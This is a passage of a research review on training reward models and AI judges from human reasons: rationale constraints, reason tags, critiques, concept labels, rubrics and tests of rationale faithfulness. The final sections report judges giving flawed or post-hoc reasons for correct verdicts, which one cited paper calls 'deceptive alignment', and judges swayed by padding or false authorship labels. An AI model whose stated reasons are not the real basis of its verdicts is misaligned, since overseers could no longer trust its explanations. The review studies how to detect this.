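With numerical input, the simpler method gained nothing from the reasons. Removing ReCouPLe's constraint on the remainder lowered its accuracy on two tasks from 87.2% to 72.6%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from assuming that only the stated reason mattered. That assumption holds for the cubes, but an annotator who writes "A gives the limit" may also have cared about the tone. The looser version of ReCouPLe requires only that the stated reason account for more of the lead than everything else does. In a test with several reasons and a misleading background colour, it scored 79.3%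 and 90.0% on two tasks, compared with 71.3% and 76.0% for the strict version and 36.7% and 22.7% for labels alone.

The reason also has to connect with something in the scene. The language model has learned how "larger" relates to other words, but only training can link the word to the robot's inputs. If the larger cube had been red in every task, the network could have stored redness along the direction for "larger" and still satisfied the whole training objective. In these experiments, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, while the reason stayed the same. The shared reason probably helped by linking pairs that together ruled out colour. With numerical input and four tasks, training on the labels alone worked nearly as well.

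Annotators might not need to explain every choice. On the task of picking up a cube, strict ReCouPLe got 78.3% right when only 25% of pairs came with a reason, compared with 82.0% when every pair had one and 60.0% with labels alone. But a program wrote all the reasons, and all of them were true, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people give partial or mistaken reasons.

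### Reason tags and a control without reasons

People supplied the reasons in a smaller study. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons between simulated routes for an off-road robot. Besides choosing a route, annotators ticked tags such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". The researchers trained a network with two outputs, one that scores routes and one that predicts the tags, using the combined loss

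$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \alpha L_{\text{reason}} + \beta L_{\text{reg}}.$$

The last term is a regulariser, which keeps training stable by penalising large scores and sudden changes in score from one moment to the next. It does not use the tags.

They then trained robots on the ordinary task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned score. Three annotators compared the robots' routes without knowing which robot had produced each one.

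| Loss used for the learned score | Annotators' preference rate, weight 0.1 | Annotators' preference rate, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Labels and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Labels and regulariser | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Labels, reasons and regulariser | 67.2% | 80.0% |

The rise from 33.1% to 65.4% is not strong evidence for collecting reasons, because the regulariser in the third row did at least as well without them, and adding reasons to it brought no further improvement. With so few comparisons to learn from, almost anything that stabilises training may help. Nayak and colleagues could test this by randomly shuffling the tags among the pairs. If the shuffled tags helped as much as the real ones, the content of the reasons would not explain the gain.

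Their loss also doesn't tie the score to the tags. The network could correctly predict "safe clearance" with one output while scoring routes by their length with the other. The reasons may still have helped with safety, since robots trained with both extra terms kept the greatest average distance from obstacles at both weights. But at the lower weight, their lead over robots trained with the regulariser alone was smaller than the variation between runs.

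### Written critiques

A tag records which feature mattered but not how. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use full critiques to train a judge, a language model that discusses two answers and then names the better one. Developers usually reward such a judge only for naming the right answer, which it can do half the time by guessing. In one of the paper's examples, a judge correctly prefers one of two accounts of the French Revolution and praises its structure, whereas the human annotator rejected the other account for historical errors.

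Wang and colleagues give the judge no reward for the wrong answer, 1 for the right answer, and a bonus if its critique also matches the human one. To check for a match, another language model extracts the main points of each critique and computes an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's points that the human made with the share of the human's points that the judge made. The judge gets the bonus if F1 is above 0.5. Suppose the human made two points and the judge makes both of them among five. The shares are 40% and 100%, so F1 is 0.57 and the judge gets the bonus. If it makes both among eight, F1 is 0.40 and it gets no bonus, which discourages the judge from listing every point it can.

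They compared this judge with one trained identically but without the bonus. Across seven benchmarks, they report an average accuracy of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. However, the seven scores they print for the judge trained with critiques average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2, unless one of those scores is a misprint. That judge still did better on all seven benchmarks, six of which had supplied no human critiques for training.

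Because critiques are expensive, Wang and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the bonus for pairs without critiques. When this model was continually updated during training, the judge did about as well as one that had human critiques for every pair. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed made the judge worse than using no critiques at all, which they attribute to conflicting reward signals. A method that works with reasons for every pair can therefore fail when only some pairs have them, although ReCouPLe worked well in that case.

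### Labels on named concepts

A developer can avoid free text by asking which answer is better in particular respects. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity, safety and readability. Their reward model first estimates how an answer does on each concept and then computes

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x, y),$$

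where $c_k$ is the answer's score on concept $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that concept for this prompt. Because the weights depend on the prompt, verbosity can count for an answer to one question and against an answer to another.

Asking ten extra questions about every pair would be expensive, so the method asks only those with the highest expected information gain. Suppose two equally plausible versions of the model both give a 50% chance that A is the more readable answer. The label will look like a coin toss to either version, so it can't help us choose between them. If one version gives a 90% chance that A is safer and the other gives 10%, the answer will strongly favour one of them. We can measure this by taking the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, here 1 bit, and subtracting the average uncertainty of the separate predictions, 0.47 bits, for a gain of 0.53 bits. For readability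 the gain is zero. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain negative or zero.)

Choosing questions this way taught the model the concepts faster than choosing them at random, but the model predicted preferences about equally well either way. The benefit is therefore a more readable model. The labels came from GPT-4o, not people.

Concept labels also leave out the annotator's reason for her preference. She can label A as both more correct and more verbose without saying which of these made her prefer it. If the two always go together, the weights $w_k$ are as hard to determine as before, and only a rationale such as "because it's correct" would separate the two features.

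### Rubrics written before the verdict

Asking for the standard before the comparison prevents people from inventing it to fit their choice. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, a test of reward models on Chinese legal questions. For each question, annotators with legal knowledge used a reference answer to write a rubric of what a sound response must contain. Fixed rules scored the responses where they could, and a language model scored the rest using the rubric. The researchers then paired responses with clearly different scores and kept only the 1,331 pairs on which a human checker agreed with the result.

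In a blind recheck of 5% of these pairs, people agreed with each other 79.2% of the time. The study had no comparison group working without rubrics, and the researchers had already removed the closest and most disputed pairs, so we can't tell how much of that agreement came from the rubrics.

They did test whether language models judge better after writing a rubric of their own, and separately whether seeing the reference answer helps.

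| Judge | Accuracy with neither | After writing its own rubric | With the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 80.7% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | 71.8% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 75.9% | 79.3% |

Writing a rubric made little difference to four of the judges and lowered Kimi K2.5's score by nearly nine points. Huang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models' rubrics were too generic, with criteria such as clarity and completeness, while the annotators' rubrics named the legal points at issue. The reference answers helped every judge. Some of that benefit was to be expected, because the annotators had based their rubrics on the same answers. But it also fits the idea that these judges were limited more by a lack of legal knowledge than by the lack of a list of standards.

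### Whether a judge's rationale is the basis of its verdict

A judge can pick the right answer and give a poor reason for it. Wang and colleagues found that flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% from a small model trained as a judge. *R-Align* (2026) calls this "spurious correctness". *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that judges' reasons become less like people's when training rewards only the verdict. Rewarding both the verdict and the reasons reversed this and raised accuracy by an average of 5% on two benchmarks. A right answer with a bad explanation isn't evidence of an attempt to deceive, though the paper calls the mismatch "deceptive alignment".

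Wang and colleagues count a critique as "flawed" if it has too little in common with a human one, so a judge could fail by noticing a real merit that the annotator didn't mention. In 45 of 49 cases, the measure agreed with hand-made labels of whether the critique was correct, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

A rationale can also match a person's without being the basis of the verdict. A judge might pick an answer because it is longer and then give the point about accuracy that annotators usually make. Rewarding similarity to human critiques could teach it to write such points more convincingly. The gains in accuracy suggest that training changed more than the wording, but they don't show that any particular critique led to the verdict.

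One proposal is to make judges give their reasons first. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tested two ways of doing this on five small open models that judged summaries. In one, the judge considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the other, it wrote notes on these criteria with supporting quotations, then had to score the summaries from the notes without changing the notes.

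The judges compared two paraphrases of the same summary with false labels about what kind of program had written each, and then saw the true labels. When they gave no reasons first, they changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. Considering the criteria first hardly helped (76% to 82%), but fixed notes reduced the figure to between 5% and 22%. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts shifted towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. The shift was 9 to 14 points with criteria first, perhaps because a judge looking for completeness mistakes padding for it, and at most 2 points with fixed notes.

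So asking for reasons before the verdict is not enough if the judge can still adjust them. The fixed notes did much better, but judges using them also called 82% to 94% of near-identical pairs a tie. A tie is the right verdict for such pairs, but some of the improvement may come from greater caution. The study gives no confidence intervals, and its researchers don't claim to have shown that the explanations are faithful.

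A more direct test is to change the fact that a rationale relies on. For *JPO*, legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury, so that the outcome should change. Models trained on rationales that went from the facts to the answer changed their predictions correctly much more often than models trained on rationales that began with the answer. How a rationale is written can therefore affect which facts a model's later predictions depend on.

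A developer could use the same test on a judge whose stated reason for preferring answer A about the painkiller is that A includes the dose limit. If the developer deleted the limit and the judge still picked A, the limit wasn't decisive, though it might have had some influence.
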